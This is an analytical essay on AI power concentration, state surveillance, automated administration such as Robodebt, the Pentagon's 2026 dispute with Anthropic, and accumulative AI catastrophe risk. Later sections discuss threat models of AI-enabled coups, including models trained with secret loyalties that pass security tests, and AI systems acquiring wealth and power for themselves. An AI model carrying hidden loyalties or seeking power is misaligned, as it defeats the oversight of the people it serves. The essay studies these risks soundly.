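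Governments may depend on AI companies even if the companies don't lobby them. On the podcast Capitalisn't, the hosts said that AI-related investment added 1.1 percentage points to American economic growth in the first half of 2025, more than consumer spending did. They also cited a calculation that AI-related shares had produced 75% of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT's release. A president who severely restricted the industry could therefore cause a recession and shrink millions of people's retirement savings.

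AI executives also have unusual access to heads of government. *The Oligarchy Problem in American Foreign Policy* (Sitaraman, 2026) describes the G7 summit of June 2026, where Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind sat on either side of President Donald Trump. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sat beside President Emmanuel Macron of France. The seating shows status more than control, and the US government has put pressure on AI companies, including Anthropic.

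At some companies, very few people have the final say. Mark Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes at Meta while owning roughly an eighth of its shares. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together have just over half the votes at its parent company, Alphabet. Other shareholders can sell their shares but cannot outvote them. One or two people can therefore decide how a company with billions of users deals with a government.

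Companies can also influence what governments know. Narayanan said on the podcast that technology companies hold so much of the data and computing power that outside researchers have become "subservient". He wants at least some academic experts to take no money from the industry. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* argues that researchers may be allowed to study the most advanced systems but lack the computing power to test the companies' claims about them.

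The economist Luigi Zingales, one of the podcast's hosts, has described the same loop between profits and political influence that worries Acemoglu and Johnson. Narayanan expects regulation to slow the use of AI in medicine and other sensitive fields, but Zingales pointed out to him that powerful people in Silicon Valley are trying to get rid of those regulations.

Narayanan agreed that the merging interests of government and technology companies were worrying, but he doubted that the deregulators were close to winning. If they did win, he said, it would be "a democracy problem" more than an AI problem. That answer is in tension with his and Kapoor's list of AI's systemic risks, which includes democratic backsliding and concentrated power. If companies use profits from AI to dismantle the rules meant to control it, the political failure is part of the harm that Narayanan and Kapoor warn about.

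### The lawsuit over slowing down

A lawsuit filed in September 2026 shows how competition and safety can conflict. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four paying chatbot users sued the companies in federal court in California on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable.

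The complaint centres on 12 September, when Amodei published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk publicly agreed the same day. The plaintiffs also point to a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The plaintiffs object to rivals slowing down together, not to a company slowing its own work.

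Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the US government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman said OpenAI did not think it needed to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting.

The lawsuit's claims are allegations, and public statements of support don't by themselves prove an illegal agreement. But if four companies could slow the whole field by agreement, they would together have considerable market power, whatever the index shows about each of them. If Chinese companies and open-weight developers would overtake them, the agreement would harm customers less but also do less for safety.

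Narayanan and Kapoor mostly expect regulation to prevent companies from competing at the expense of safety. Regulation would make a private agreement unnecessary and let elected governments, rather than four executives, decide how much progress the public should give up.

### Whether anyone has been harmed yet

There is little evidence that concentration among AI developers has raised prices or slowed innovation. Goldstein and Salib go further, arguing that some market power might be good and that the industry is highly innovative despite having few companies. Their evidence is a good reason not to assume that having few competitors is harmful in itself, but it has little bearing on political power or gatekeeping.

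Low prices are not conclusive either, because investors pay part of the cost of building AI. A company can sell cheaply while it gains customers, then raise prices once its rivals have left. That strategy works only if new rivals can't enter afterwards, so the cost of catching up matters here too.

Google's monopoly in search, the clearest proven case of entrenchment, developed before modern chatbots. AI companies' bargaining power may already have done some harm to the press. Narayanan and Kapoor describe many of the deals between AI companies and news publishers as exploitative, because publishers are much weaker and can't bargain together. They suggest requiring the two sides to negotiate under a regulator's supervision. They don't estimate how much money publishers have lost, and payments could also be low because one publisher's articles add little to a chatbot.

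Narayanan and Kapoor do not estimate how severe corporate concentration could become. Their comparison with a catastrophic loss of data suggests they consider the extreme case very grave, but the present market is far from that case. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* calls the growing power of the largest technology companies economically and politically dangerous even without a conventional monopoly. That description of the political risk is fair but hard to test.

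Waiting for proof of harm could also give a company time to entrench itself. The US government sued Google over search in 2020, when the company had already dominated the market for more than a decade. The court ruled against Google in 2024 and ordered remedies in 2025. If an AI company became the default assistant on most phones, a case that took as long might end after many users and businesses had come to depend on that assistant.

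## State power: surveillance, automated administration and democratic decline

Narayanan and Kapoor list eleven systemic harms, including mass surveillance, democratic backsliding and the enabling of authoritarianism. They don't explain how AI would bring these about, but other research and recent events suggest several ways.

Watching people used to take a lot of labour. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, employed about 91,000 people full-time in a country of 16 million, or one for every 180 residents. China would need almost 8 million employees to match that ratio. Facial recognition software can search the footage from thousands of cameras for one face, and language models can read more messages than any agency has the staff to read.

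Automated decisions can also make it harder for people to challenge the state. Someone who disagrees with an official's decision can ask for reasons and appeal. But if software made the decision, officials may not know the reasons, and the software can make mistakes faster than tribunals can correct them.

A government that can block an AI company's products gains leverage over what the company builds, whom it serves and perhaps what its managers say in public.

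### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence on surveillance comes from *AI-tocracy* (2022), in which the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied whether Chinese officials buy facial recognition to control protest, and whether it works. They identified 7,837 Chinese companies that make the technology and 28,023 AI contracts with police and other security agencies, then compared the contracts with news reports of unrest. *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*, MIT News' account of the version published in 2023, reports 9,267 incidents between 2014 and 2020.

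Security agencies bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest in their prefecture (roughly, a city and its surroundings). Purchases had not been rising before the unrest, and local schools, hospitals and banks did not buy more AI after it. This makes it less likely that fast-growing cities simply had both more protests and bigger technology budgets. The economists found similar results when they used only the unrest they could predict from the weather. People protest more on fine days, but fine weather gives police no other obvious reason to buy software, so this comparison is closer to an experiment.

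It was harder to establish whether the purchases reduced unrest, because police buy the most AI where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared how much fine weather increased unrest in different prefectures. An increase of one standard deviation in a prefecture's past purchases of security AI halved this effect, so fine weather that would otherwise have brought ten extra incidents brought about five. Unrest also spread less from neighbouring prefectures. The effect of the weather did not change with AI purchases by agencies outside security, a prefecture's history of unrest or its leader's chances of promotion.

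Although the weather is random, the software was not placed at random. Security agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest, so the study can't fully separate the effect of the software from that of the cameras or of stricter policing in general. The data on unrest come from news reports, which Chinese officials censor. Results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which officials probably censor to different degrees, so censorship is unlikely to fully explain the results. Beraja and colleagues do not conclude that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

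They also found that police forces hired fewer people in the year after buying facial recognition, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks. This is fairly direct evidence that AI reduces the labour needed to watch people.

The purchases also helped the industry. Companies produced about 49% more software in the two years after winning a government contract, according to MIT News, and some of it was for commercial customers. One reason may be that the contracts gave companies access to government data, such as street video, that they could use to train other products. Because the state was a paying customer, the market forces that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on to keep AI under human control instead gave these companies a reason to help the police.

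### Selling surveillance abroad

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) found 1,636 export deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China had the most, with 250, followed by the United States with 215. After accounting for its sales of other advanced technology, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, a pattern the researchers did not find in American exports.

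Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy from China in years of unrest. A one-standard-deviation rise in unrest was associated with a 7 to 10 percentage point increase in the chance of a deal that year, though the estimate is only just distinguishable from zero. Mature democracies did not buy more in such years.

Among the autocracies and weak democracies, elections tended to become less free and fair in those that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest. Only one of the 21 heaviest buyers (about 5%) later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 others (about 22%). But even if the purchases made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance about 11% of the time.

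Beraja and colleagues do not claim that the technology caused the decline. A government determined to stay in power may buy cameras, import weapons and harass the opposition at the same time, and they found a similar pattern for imports of Chinese arms. American surveillance AI bought during unrest was associated with a decline of about the same size, though that estimate is less certain. The kind of government buying the technology may therefore matter more than which country it comes from.

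### Surveillance in democracies

In the same data, mature democracies averaged 18 import deals each, about twice as many as weak democracies and autocracies, partly because mature democracies are richer. Their elections did not deteriorate as they bought more Chinese technology. But the data end in 2021, and surveillance can do harm that does not show up in elections.

London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than 3 million faces with live facial recognition in the year to September 2025 and made 962 arrests as a result. Police delete the images of passers-by who aren't on a watchlist. The system produced ten false alerts, eight of them involving Black people. By these figures, the technology now makes few mistakes, so the stronger objection is that people can no longer count on being anonymous in a crowd.

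In the United States, agencies have used software to combine and search existing records. In April 2025 the immigration enforcement agency, ICE, agreed to pay the software company Palantir about $30 million for a system to help choose people for deportation and track their departure. In March 2025 the State Department had reportedly begun using AI to search foreign students' social media accounts for apparent support for Hamas. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that the administration's policy of arresting and deporting foreign students and academics for pro-Palestinian speech violated the First Amendment. The ruling did not stop agencies from searching accounts with AI.

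AI tools in democracies can share some features with those in autocracies. Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* describes a study of systems that governments have built or used. The systems include a policing platform in Xinjiang and face-based payment in the Moscow metro, but also an Israeli military system for identifying militants and a welfare fraud detector developed by the city of Amsterdam. The researchers criticised the Israeli system, Lavender, for encouraging people to rely too heavily on automated decisions, which makes it harder to hold anyone accountable.

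### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is one of the best-documented cases of automated administration causing harm. From 2015 to 2019 the government used it to find people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits because they under-reported their income. The scheme averaged a person's annual income from tax records over the year's 26 fortnights. If the average was higher than the income the person had reported while on benefits, the government demanded repayment unless the person could prove the calculation wrong.

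Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in six months of work and was unemployed for the other six. She correctly reported no income for the 13 fortnights in which she claimed benefits. The scheme would assume that she had earned A$1,000 in each and had cheated. To clear her name, she might need payslips from several years earlier.

Staff had previously investigated such mismatches themselves, sometimes by contacting employers. Dropping most of that work allowed the government to increase its inquiries from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. It unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. Families told a royal commission that relatives had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

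People could appeal, but for more than two years their appeals did not stop the scheme. In early 2017, a member of the appeals tribunal began ruling that averaged income could not prove a debt. The government did not challenge these rulings or change its practice, so they helped only the people who had appealed. It stopped relying on averages in November 2019, when it faced a Federal Court challenge it could not win, and agreed to refunds the following year. The royal commission later called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and in 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

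Robodebt's software matched records and divided annual income by 26, so it involved no AI in the modern sense. The harm came from removing the staff who would have noticed the error, and from making claimants prove their innocence. A model that learns from data could make matters worse, because a claimant can explain in one sentence why an average is wrong but can't easily dispute a risk score that nobody understands.

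Narayanan and Kapoor compiled a list of about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour, including crime and child maltreatment, and make decisions about them. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they report that most used decades-old statistical techniques, and they offer this as evidence that advanced AI spreads slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. But it also means that slow diffusion offers little protection against harmful automation, since a government can do great damage with simple statistics.

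Narayanan and Kapoor warn against laws that treat every automated decision as if it were unsupervised, which would discourage better ways of supervising systems without checking each case. The warning is reasonable, but such supervision works only if successful appeals lead someone to examine the whole system.

### Moving too fast and too slowly

The essay gives two American examples of governments using AI carelessly. In one, New York City introduced a chatbot in 2023 to help business owners follow its rules. The chatbot told some users that employers could take a share of workers' tips and that landlords could refuse tenants who paid with housing vouchers, both of which are illegal. Narayanan and Kapoor think the city didn't test it enough.

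They also call many uses of AI by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) dubious. President Trump created DOGE in January 2025 to cut federal spending. One of its engineers used a language model to choose contracts for the Department of Veterans Affairs to cancel. The program read only the beginning of each contract and greatly overestimated the value of some.

Business owners could ignore the chatbot's advice, an option welfare claimants did not have with Robodebt notices. But the city might later fine an owner who had followed its chatbot's advice, which would give that owner good reason to trust the city less.

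Narayanan and Kapoor think governments can also lose legitimacy by moving too slowly. Tax and welfare rules are so complicated that many people already ask commercial chatbots about them. If governments offer nothing better, private companies will take over a basic public function with less accountability. The essay cites the legal scholar Nicholas Bagley, who argues that agencies focus so much on procedure that they perform badly and lose the legitimacy the procedures were supposed to provide.

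Narayanan and Kapoor give no example of a government that lost public trust by adopting AI too slowly, so the warning against moving too slowly has less evidence than the one about haste. Both warnings may be right about different tasks. A well-tested chatbot that explains a tax form would help many people, and its mistakes would do limited damage, but software that takes money from people needs far more caution.

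### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the US government repeatedly used its power over AI companies, and its first big dispute was partly about surveillance. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from a court opinion. Anthropic allowed national security agencies to use Claude, but its contracts prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to write contracts that permitted any lawful use. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept these terms, and it refused.

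On 3 March Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude in Pentagon systems a supply-chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered staff to remove Claude within 180 days. The declaration also bars contractors from using it in their work for the Pentagon.

The two sides' terms differ because mass surveillance can be legal. American agencies have bought people's location records from data brokers without a warrant. AI could combine such records with other data into detailed profiles of millions of people.

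The government's argument was about reliability. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that a federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to prevent it from doing national security work the Pentagon considered authorised. A democratic argument also supports the government's position, since voters can replace a president but have no say over Anthropic's management.

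A federal judge in California had reached a different conclusion about a parallel designation made under another law. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the judge called the designation "unlawful retaliation" and found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security. According to Huamani, the judge found that the Pentagon had punished the company for criticising the Pentagon's views on how to use AI.

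The rulings concern different legal powers, so neither overturns the other. Both courts could be partly right, since a government may have a genuine security concern and still act to punish a critic. A customer can normally drop a supplier whose terms it dislikes, and OpenAI agreed terms with the Pentagon within days. Declaring the supplier a security risk goes further, because it shows other companies what might happen to them if they refuse.

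### Controls on new models

In June the government restricted who could use new models. Trump signed an executive order, prompted largely by the cybersecurity risks of advanced AI (Brennan Center, 2026). The order asked companies to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and it ruled out mandatory licensing. But on 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) argues that this was exactly what the order had ruled out.

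The controls banned all foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* explains that in practice this was close to a complete ban, because Anthropic could not quickly tell which users were foreign nationals. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days.

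RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI, under pressure from the administration but without a formal order, first released GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default.

The security reasons deserve some weight. A model that finds software flaws can help a foreign intelligence service break into a power company, and a short delay gives the company time to fix those flaws. But critics doubted that security explained the government's choices. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the system arbitrary and suggested that the administration was using it to hurt a company it disliked. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* described a series of decisions about individual companies, made without clear rules.

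The James Madison Institute explains how such power could grow. A company earns nothing from an unreleased model, so officials who control the release can demand concessions. They might ask for safety tests at first, and later for changes to what the model says about politics.

Courts are a weaker safeguard than Just Security suggested when it argued that they would quickly block a licensing system with no basis in law. Existing law already gave the Commerce Department power over exports, and OpenAI agreed to limit its release, which left no order for anyone to challenge. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the administration finalised its framework for the most advanced models in August but did not publish it, and argues that the framework is voluntary only in name. Because the rules are unpublished, people outside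 the government can't easily tell whether officials are treating companies equally.

### Why Kapoor and Narayanan expect the powers to last

Kapoor and Narayanan raised this danger in May, before the export controls. In their reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they cited Anthropic's supply-chain label and rumours of licensing as worrying examples of state control over AI. They argue that each advance would require new restrictions because other developers soon catch up, and that other technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses would prompt similar demands. They fear "a permanent expansion of government powers" over what people can build, publish and research.

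The history they cite includes both expansions of state power and limits on it. Terrorist attacks with dynamite helped lead to the expansion of FBI surveillance, which the public came to accept. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, a Senate bill would have made it a crime to put any bomb-making instructions online, but the final law covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. So governments sometimes accept limits on new powers, at least when legislators debate those powers openly.

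Kapoor and Narayanan also think, on principle, that a liberal state should not restrict freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they put many beliefs about AI catastrophe in that category. Wherever possible, they would leave control over AI with the organisations and people who use it, and they would divide oversight among several regulators.

The June export controls fit Kapoor and Narayanan's definition of an extraordinary measure well. Officials acted before anyone had demonstrated serious harm, stopped honest users along with dangerous ones, and did so without a new law. But the controls ended in less than three weeks, so they are weak evidence of permanent control. The unpublished framework is a better example of lasting control, because companies may have to deal with it for every new model. Kapoor and Narayanan had thought the rumoured plan for voluntary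 testing relatively mild and potentially useful, since it could give defenders time to prepare. Whether it stays mild depends largely on what happens to a company that refuses testing.

Proponents of the "AI as normal technology" view prefer spreading AI widely as a remedy, which would make it harder for a president to control the supply of AI. But it would do little to restrain the police, who could use the same cheap models to search footage and messages.

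### Does AI change what states can do?

Much of the evidence supports the claim that AI amplifies existing instabilities. The Australian government harmed hundreds of thousands of people without using AI. Chinese surveillance technology was associated with worse elections in autocracies and weak democracies, but not in mature democracies. Governments bought the technology after unrest had begun, and many were already repressive.

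A large enough fall in the cost of surveillance can change what a state is able to do. No government could hire enough people to read every citizen's messages, so citizens who had not attracted attention were fairly safe. Language models could remove that protection without any change in the law.

Repression also depends on people who can refuse to take part. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched in Leipzig, and the East German security forces did not attack them. A ruler who needs fewer officers has less reason to worry about their loyalty, and in an extreme case could attempt a coup using AI for work that once required willing soldiers. The fall in Chinese police hiring is a small sign of such a change, although police who use facial recognition still need officers to make arrests, and those officers could refuse.

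The amplifier claim therefore explains the source of the danger better than its potential size. A government has to want more control before it uses AI to get it, but cheap surveillance could give it more control than earlier governments could afford.

### Courts and reversibility

Independent courts make the clearest difference to whether people can undo the harm, but they are often slow.

| Case | What limited it | Time taken |
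|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | A challenge in Australia's Federal Court | About four years |
| Live facial recognition in South Wales | A 2020 appeal ruling that officers had too much discretion | About three years, after which police resumed under new rules |
| Pentagon action against Anthropic | A California ruling against one designation, while another court upheld the other | Unresolved nine months after it began |
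| Export controls on Claude | The Commerce Department lifted them | 18 days |
| Facial recognition in China | No independent court can stop it | No end in sight |

The quickest reversal came from the officials who had imposed the restriction, so it is weak evidence of how well courts protect companies. Even where courts are strong, the harm to individuals can still be severe, and refunds could not help the people who had died after receiving Robodebt notices. But a court can end a scheme, and voters can remove the ministers responsible.

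Where courts are weak, the harm could last as long as the regime. Beraja and colleagues suggest that surveillance AI, weapons and unfair elections may together entrench undemocratic governments. Narayanan and Kapoor judge how severe systemic harms could be in general, but not how severe the harm from state power could be.

Countries can also move from one group to the other. A government that took control of the courts in a mature democracy would inherit every camera and database that earlier governments had installed under legal limits. London's police now delete the faces of people who aren't on a watchlist, but a new government could order them to keep the images, and they wouldn't need any new equipment to do so.

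## Whether systemic harms could add up to catastrophe

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say the eleven systemic harms together are "unlikely to be existential" but "still extremely serious". They are comparing their view with that of the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who thinks such harms could eventually bring down civilisation. She and most writers on the subject define an existential catastrophe as either human extinction or an irreversible decline in humanity's potential. Because such a decline need not kill everyone, an existential harm might not look much like a disaster at first.

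### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) calls a risk decisive if a single abrupt event would cause the catastrophe, such as a superintelligent system seizing the world's resources. A risk is accumulative if many smaller disruptions weaken society over a long period, until a shock it could once have survived causes irreversible collapse. She compares this with climate change, in which emissions that are almost harmless individually can do great harm in total.

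Her main illustration is a scenario set in 2040:

1. Fake recordings become nearly impossible to detect. Political groups use personalised propaganda to influence elections and stir up unrest.
2. Criminals use AI to take over household devices and attack power grids with them. AI also helps small laboratories develop dangerous pathogens.
3. Governments, including democratic ones, adopt mass surveillance in the name of national security. People censor themselves and stop trusting the media and public institutions.
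4. The richest 0.1% come to own more than 70% of the world's wealth, and companies resist the taxes that would pay for a basic income. Automated trading makes markets less stable.
5. An AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash and people riot.
6. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communications begin to fail, governments are too busy at home to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

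Narayanan and Kapoor say their shift in focus roughly matches Kasirzadeh's distinction, with two differences. Her account relies heavily on attackers, whereas they are concerned with the current path of capitalism. They also doubt that the result would be existential.

The difference over attackers is smaller than it seems, because Kasirzadeh's theory requires a shock but not an attack. The shock could be a faulty software update on the scale of CrowdStrike's or a severe solar storm. Criminals make her scenario worse, but a society weakened only by inequality and distrust would also cope badly with a long blackout.

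The disagreement about recovery matters more. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected. Connections spread failures, but they also let one country send generators and engineers to another. In the scenario, nobody can help because everything fails at once, but she assumes this more than she demonstrates it. She sees no reason to think accumulative catastrophe is less likely than the decisive kind, but gives no probability for either. She suggests that researchers test the idea with computer simulations.

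Kasirzadeh's theory is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor even without the catastrophe it ends in. They rely on resilience to protect society from catastrophes, and she argues that systemic harms destroy it. An engineered disease will kill more people if local newspapers have closed and half the population ignores official advice. Systemic harms could therefore make the catastrophic risks worse, which is a better reason to take these harms seriously than the claim that they matter more than catastrophes.

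### How one harm could feed another

Narayanan and Kapoor list the harms but say little about how they interact. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people are wrong to expect the economy, culture and government to keep one another in check. The influence each has on the others can do harm as easily as good. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape laws and public attitudes.

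A similar chain for AI might begin with companies that grow rich and buy political influence. They could use that influence to avoid paying publishers. Publishers would then employ fewer reporters to watch officials, who could expand surveillance with less resistance. Some evidence, mostly from outside AI, supports several of these links. In 2023 Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada rather than pay publishers under a new law. The economists James Snyder and David Strömberg found in 2010 that members of the US Congress who got less local newspaper coverage did less for their constituents and were less likely to testify at hearings.

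| Link | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth buys political influence | Documented for older industries, plausible for AI | The tobacco campaign; AI companies' political spending, whose effect nobody has measured |
| Corporate power weakens the press | Documented for social media, plausible for AI | Meta's removal of news in Canada |
| A weaker press weakens checks on officials | Documented | Snyder and Strömberg's study of Congress |
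| Weaker checks lead to more surveillance | Plausible | Sales of surveillance AI to weak democracies, where cause and effect are unclear |
| Surveillance discourages dissent | Documented as a correlation | A 2024 study of self-censorship that Kasirzadeh cites |
| Shared AI models make power easier to seize | Conjectured | Reasoning only |
| AI sets off the whole chain | Conjectured | No known case |

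Each harm can also fail to lead to the next. Kasirzadeh mentions Poland, where the authorities used Pegasus, spyware that secretly takes over phones, against civil society groups. But Polish voters removed the government in 2023, and the new parliament opened an inquiry into the spyware.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team consider only feedback that makes matters worse, and describe societies sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. This is a little unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for temporary recoveries and expects citizens to resist surveillance, though in her account governments respond with more surveillance. Still, organised resistance plays a much smaller part in both accounts than it has in history. The Industrial Revolution, for example, gave rise to socialist movements.

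Jedlička doesn't think resistance makes the future safe, because people act on what they expect from AI. Customers who wrongly expect a bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. Similarly, fear of mass unemployment could lead to sensible reforms or to violent conflict, possibly before AI has replaced many workers.

Whether the harms level off or keep growing depends on the strength of the feedback. Suppose companies gain one unit of political influence, and the resulting damage to the press and the courts brings them another half a unit. If each further round brings half as much as the one before, their total influence settles at 2 units. If each round brings 90% as much, the total is 10. If each round brings more than the one before, influence keeps growing until something else stops it. Opposition from voters, judges or rival companies lowers this percentage. Nobody has measured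 it for AI, so nobody knows which outcome to expect.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues also describe a possible catastrophe in which AI systems do what their owners ask while people as a whole gradually lose the ability to influence their own societies. It would require neither an attacker nor a sudden collapse.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They think it matters even more that economies and governments have always depended on people. In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour and consumer spending is about 70% of output, so companies need people both as workers and as customers. If AI did most of the work, many people would have less to spend, and companies would have less reason to make what those people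 need. A company that kept people in charge of its decisions might also lose business to a faster rival that didn't.

Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and that need gave them a reason to educate their citizens and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by taxes from AI companies with states funded by oil, which can ignore their citizens because they don't depend on them for revenue. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions can evidently survive a change in the source of revenue.

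The argument about culture is more speculative. Until now, a movement that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them. If AI systems could create and spread ideas without human followers, an ideology that was disastrous for people might survive.

In the milder outcome, people might be rich but have little say. Kulveit and colleagues compare them with Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions are flourishing in some ways but who remain marginal in the countries where they live. In the worse outcome, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in extinction.

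Good economic news wouldn't rule out systemic harms adding up to catastrophe. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues use, wages rise during the early stages of automation, then collapse before AI can do every task. Healthy wages are therefore compatible with both their view and Narayanan and Kapoor's, at least until quite late in automation.

Kulveit and colleagues also see a danger in redistribution, which Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. If most people lived on government payments, they could no longer pressure the government by striking or withholding taxes, and they would be vulnerable to threats to stop the payments. Giving citizens shares in AI companies, one of Milanović's proposals, would help somewhat because the income would be their property, but a government that controlled the courts could still confiscate the shares.

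The weakest step in the argument is from losing economic importance to permanently losing political influence. Retired people do little paid work and rarely serve in armies, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners have working children, and that the officials who set pensions expect to grow old themselves. But the example shows that votes can protect people whose labour nobody needs, as long as elections remain free.

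*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists gradual loss of control as a catastrophe. Much of the defence it proposes lies outside AI systems, in managing how society adopts AI and making sure people can meet their basic needs. Narayanan and Kapoor could support both measures without accepting that failing to take them would lead to catastrophe.

### Seizing power with AI

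A small group could also take power deliberately. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue that very advanced AI would make this possible even in established democracies. They describe three dangers:

- A head of state or military commander could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that person.
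- The head of an AI project could build systems with a secret loyalty, such as military robots that pass every security test and later take part in a coup.
- A few officials or executives could have exclusive access to AI that was far better than people at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

Coups have usually needed many people to cooperate. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev, but members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the attempt collapsed within three days.

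Suppose a coup needs 20 military units, and each has a 10% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is only about 12%. If all 20 run on the same AI model, they in effect make one decision, and the chance that they all obey is 90%. Real soldiers influence one another, so their decisions aren't fully independent, but the example shows how monoculture could remove a safeguard that nobody designed. But if a developer had reliably trained the shared model to refuse illegal orders, every unit would refuse.

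Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want developers to set rules against such uses and to check their models for secret loyalties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, and more than one group to have access to the most capable models.

That last recommendation partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's case against nonproliferation, because restricting powerful AI to a few organisations would create the exclusive access that the Forethought researchers fear. But wide access to chatbots would do little against a commander who controlled the only armed robots. Narayanan and Kapoor don't address that danger, because their essay leaves out military AI.

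The coup argument is a forecast about AI systems that are more capable and more trusted than the ones armies use now, and no one has carried out such a coup. But it is more precise than the argument about gradual disempowerment because it includes who might act, what they would need and how others could stop them.

### Amodei's warning

Dario Amodei, whose company is building the kind of AI in question, takes a similar view in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million people appearing around 2027, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He worries that the country might be hostile or might help terrorists. But he also worries that a dictator or a company might use it to dominate the world, and that even a peaceful one might cause mass unemployment or extreme concentration of wealth.

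Amodei puts concentrated wealth and power on the same list as terrorism and loss of control, while Narayanan and Kapoor place them in a separate, less severe class. The Decoder reports that he identifies four tools an autocracy could use against its own citizens: swarms of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, propaganda tailored to individuals over years, and AI strategy advisers. He wants democracies to use AI for defence, except in ways that would make them more like autocracies.

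According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he also sees AI companies as a source of risk. In an interview that Fortune (2026) quoted a month later, he said that power had become concentrated in the industry "almost overnight, almost by accident". Chief executives rarely say this about their own industry, although the warning may also help Anthropic present itself as the responsible choice.

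Amodei doubts the idea that rival AI systems will keep one another in check, as rival states sometimes do, because developers train their systems in similar ways and the methods could fail everywhere at once. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks Amodei still worries too much about which people will own the wealth and too little about AI systems acquiring it for themselves. If Mowshowitz is right, keeping AI away from dictators would not be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

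Amodei and the normal-technology view also differ on how much time institutions will have to respond. In a later essay, Amodei argues that AI could go from an amusing toy to his "country of geniuses" in the several years Congress can take to pass a law. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that regulation is slow, but they expect AI to spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt. Robodebt is a discouraging precedent, since Australia took about four years to stop it.

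Amodei says he isn't claiming his fears are certain or even likely to come true, so his essay is better evidence of what a leading developer considers possible than of how likely it is.

### Whether rulers will still need people

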